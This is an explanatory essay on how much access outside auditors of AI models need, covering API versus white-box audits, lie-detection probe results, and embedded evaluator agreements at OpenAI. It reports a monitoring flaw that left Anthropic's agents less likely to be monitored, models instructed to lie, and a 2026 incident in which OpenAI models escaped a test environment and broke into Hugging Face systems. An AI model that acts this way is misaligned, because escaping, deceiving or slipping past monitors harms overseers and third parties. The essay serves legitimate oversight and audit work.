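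With access to the training data, the auditor could check whether the developer trained on the job board users' CVs by searching for their text. Casper and colleagues cite searches of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that earlier checks had missed. To investigate the age gap, the auditor could check whether past hiring decisions in the fine-tuning data favored younger applicants with similar qualifications. Even a strong pattern wouldn't prove that the data caused the gap. To test that, she would have to retrain the model without those decisions and compare the two versions, which may be affordable for fine-tuning but not for pretraining. She would also have to trust the developer to give her the data it actually used.

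Company records can show what the firm knew. If an internal report from March describes a 13-point age gap, the firm can't say in December that nobody had noticed. Logs of real requests would also give the auditor the random sample needed to estimate how often the assistant fails in use. But records are often incomplete. A missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran a test, and staff may have discussed the gap without writing anything down.

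Some faults lie outside the model. In March 2026, one employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws METR found, in which changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' traffic, leaving the agents much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and queries to Claude's public API wouldn't have revealed it.

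### The 2024 argument against API-only audits

Casper and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* when outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. They argue that no auditor can try every possible input, so the choice of inputs shapes the result. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its internal reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the flaw.

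Gradients make the search for failures more efficient, although they are harder to use with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. An auditor with the weights can also change the model's activations directly to try to cause a failure. Some failures are easier to reach this way than by finding the right prompt, so withstanding these attacks gives stronger assurance than withstanding prompts alone.

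Casper and colleagues add that outputs give little information about how to repair a fault. A developer can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but this may leave the underlying problem in place. They cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that auditors must disclose their access and methods if readers are to interpret the results, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny. Both conclusions are well supported. Whether black-box access is insufficient, as the title claims, depends on what the auditor wants to establish. If an auditor counts 45 rejections among 500 CVs, access to the model's weights would not make that count more rigorous.

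API auditors can also use some white-box methods by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. This helps an auditor find failures, but if such an attack doesn't work, she learns little about whether attacks designed for the closed model itself would succeed.

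The paper surveys techniques but doesn't measure how much more an auditor finds with each one. Goyal and colleagues cite one direct comparison, in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective and a team with only API access didn't. The teams may also have differed in skill. In the stroke-model audit, by contrast, auditors found almost every planted flaw using only queries.

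### How much does each resource help?

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the value of access in November 2026. Instead of a human auditor, they used a probe, a small neural network trained to audit the model from whatever information they gave it. They varied the probe's access to the model, the amount of data, and the probe's size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

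The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, each with five inputs and trained on its own artificial data. The probe received 4 to 100 queries and the model's responses to them. An error of 0.01 in the estimate is one percentage point.

| Change | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|
| Access to the model's internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |
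| More queries, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |

Internal access added little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs. The outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. The auditor of the hiring assistant therefore has a good reason to spend her money on more CVs.

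Access mattered much more for detecting manipulated answers. In the second task, a simulated company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The recruitment firm could do the same by running the CV with the 2015 graduation date and reporting the result as the verdict on the 1985 version. Goyal and colleagues made the swaps hard to spot by choosing similar inputs that the model had classified the opposite way with about the same confidence.

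A probe that saw only the predictions stayed at chance, an AUROC of 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. This fits the previous section's argument that altered verdicts can look exactly like honest ones. Access to the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Among the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, the one nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05, probably because it retains traces of which input the model really processed. Even with full access, the average across all the settings tested was only about 0.69, far from reliable detection.

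The simulated company also gave the auditor genuine activations from the wrong input. A real company might falsify the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues consider that harder than flipping a verdict. An auditor with the weights could run the query herself.

For the third task, the probes had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt either asked the model for a truthful answer or told it to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes didn't see the system prompt. Their average AUROC was roughly:

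| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts beat a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. For example, a probe that saw only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral.

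These detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, such as denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probe for Llama scored 0.49, no better than chance, on lies in which the model chose a different answer under pressure. More training data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse. The probes may have partly learned to recognize the effects of an instruction to lie, which would be missing when a model lies for another reason. A high score in a developer's own test is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch an unfamiliar kind of deception.

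The results for fairness and manipulation come from classifiers much simpler than the model behind the hiring assistant, so the exact numbers won't carry over. Some comparisons use the best of the 64 runs, which makes the probes look better than they typically would. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, which an outside auditor may not have. Goyal and colleagues didn't test access to weights, training data or records. Still, their results make it hard to defend a single access requirement for every audit.

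### Reasons to keep API-only audits

An API auditor can begin without anyone's permission, choose a question the company would prefer to avoid, and publish the answer without showing it to the company first. Assessors with deeper access usually give up some of this freedom. The 2025 contract excerpts that OpenAI released required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication. The company said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

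Many more people can audit through an API than from inside a company, and API auditors can compare companies. Gao and colleagues sent the same job applications to 14 models, while an assessor inside one company sees only that company's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. The two groups can check each other's work, and anyone with an account can try to repeat an API result.

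Queries to the live service also test what users receive. An assessor who tested only the weights of the rented model would miss any bias from the recruitment firm's system prompt.

This independence has limits, because the provider can still close the account or change the answers. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position* that evaluators also need privacy to keep their test questions from leaking to developers. They call for "mutual privacy", which would protect both the evaluator's information and the developer's. API access doesn't keep test questions private, because the auditor reveals them to the provider by sending them.

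### What companies fear, and the proposed safeguards

Companies have long resisted deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's draft AI law, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" for checking an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

The security concerns are more substantial. Remote access to a model's internals means sending credentials over the internet, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised this access might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a backdoor. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also treat security as a central problem for remote evaluations that go beyond black-box testing. On-site assessors might overhear plans unrelated to their task. A competitor could gain a lot from knowing how a company trains its models, even without the weights.

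One technical safeguard is an API that runs an auditor's white-box tools on the company's servers without letting her copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In one version, she develops her tests on a mock model, then submits them to run on the real one. Designing such an API is difficult because some combinations of outputs, such as the products of weights and activations, could let her reconstruct the weights.

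The alternative is to bring the auditor to the model. Charnock and colleagues describe European Central Bank inspectors working in lockable rooms at the bank they inspect, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, reviewers can read source code on secured computers but can't take copies away. An AI company could add vetting, confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an assessor joins a competitor. Casper and colleagues note that companies already try to recruit each other's researchers, so an assessor under such rules might pose less risk than an employee.

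Companies also worry about what an assessor might find. A federal court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could review reports for factual errors, redact sensitive details and publish a reply. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such clauses could defeat the purpose of the assessment, because the companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to use them.

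Apollo Research argues that a third-party assessor could inspect sensitive material and report only its conclusion. This protects the company's secrets, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgment, whereas someone who doubts an API audit can rerun the prompts.

### Legal powers to obtain access

The strongest access power in the EU's AI Act belongs to the European Commission. Under Article 92, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or by other technical means, including its source code. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a provider is complying with the Act when the documents it has requested aren't sufficient. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Academics and campaign groups get no access under this article unless the Commission appoints them.

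Hiring tools come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. Under those rules, national authorities can obtain documentation and the data used to train and test a system. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other ways of checking or found them insufficient. A regulator could therefore examine what the recruitment firm's customers can't see, but it would normally have to start with documents and tests.

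The EU also has a code of practice that providers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations." The requirement applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

In the United States, the requirements come mostly from the states. Charnock and colleagues describe an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions. These developers must also publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Such an audit could reveal that a company isn't following its own published safety framework, but the requirement doesn't give outsiders a general right to inspect models.

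California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. It also requires them to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition of these incidents centers on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. It was too narrow to cover an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress that month, would require audits of frontier AI companies nationally.

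Neither these laws nor New York City's bias-audit law gives the auditor of the hiring assistant a right to the firm's weights or system prompt.

### The first embedded evaluators

Companies have mostly granted deeper access voluntarily. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

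An embedded evaluator goes further by working inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff. The Hugging Face incident strengthened the case for this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor using only the public API couldn't have tested the internal models.

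The investigation afterwards showed how limited on-site access can be. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers did get some of what they asked for during the visit, including a more complete set of the agents' transcripts.

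In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 researchers and other experts responded with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

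1. Evaluators must control what they write, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators must be able to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a short list of critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
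4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding must be secure enough to survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The letter adds that embedded evaluation should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it.

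OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on September 22. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often give companies this time because attackers can exploit an unfixed flaw. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that attackers can't exploit, such as a misleading safety claim.

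### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
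| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests measure deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |

The assessors get access that no API offers. METR, for example, can sample versions of the model from different points in the training run and read the records of its monitors. The four assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they wouldn't answer questions about a recruitment firm's product, even if the product uses an OpenAI model.

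Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms of deeper access. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and office space. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings.

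Transluce has editorial control, an improvement on the written approval required in OpenAI's earlier contracts. But OpenAI can still request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which is much broader than the exceptions in the open letter. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to test these models, and the Hugging Face incident involved models of this kind.

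Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts what it can publish from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that some information was missing, but not that it concerned a monitor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

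NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the employees with the most to say. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might find problems they hadn't thought to ask about.

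Transluce says its access is "not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and the choice of assessors, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since its findings are mainly for the company's researchers.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details.
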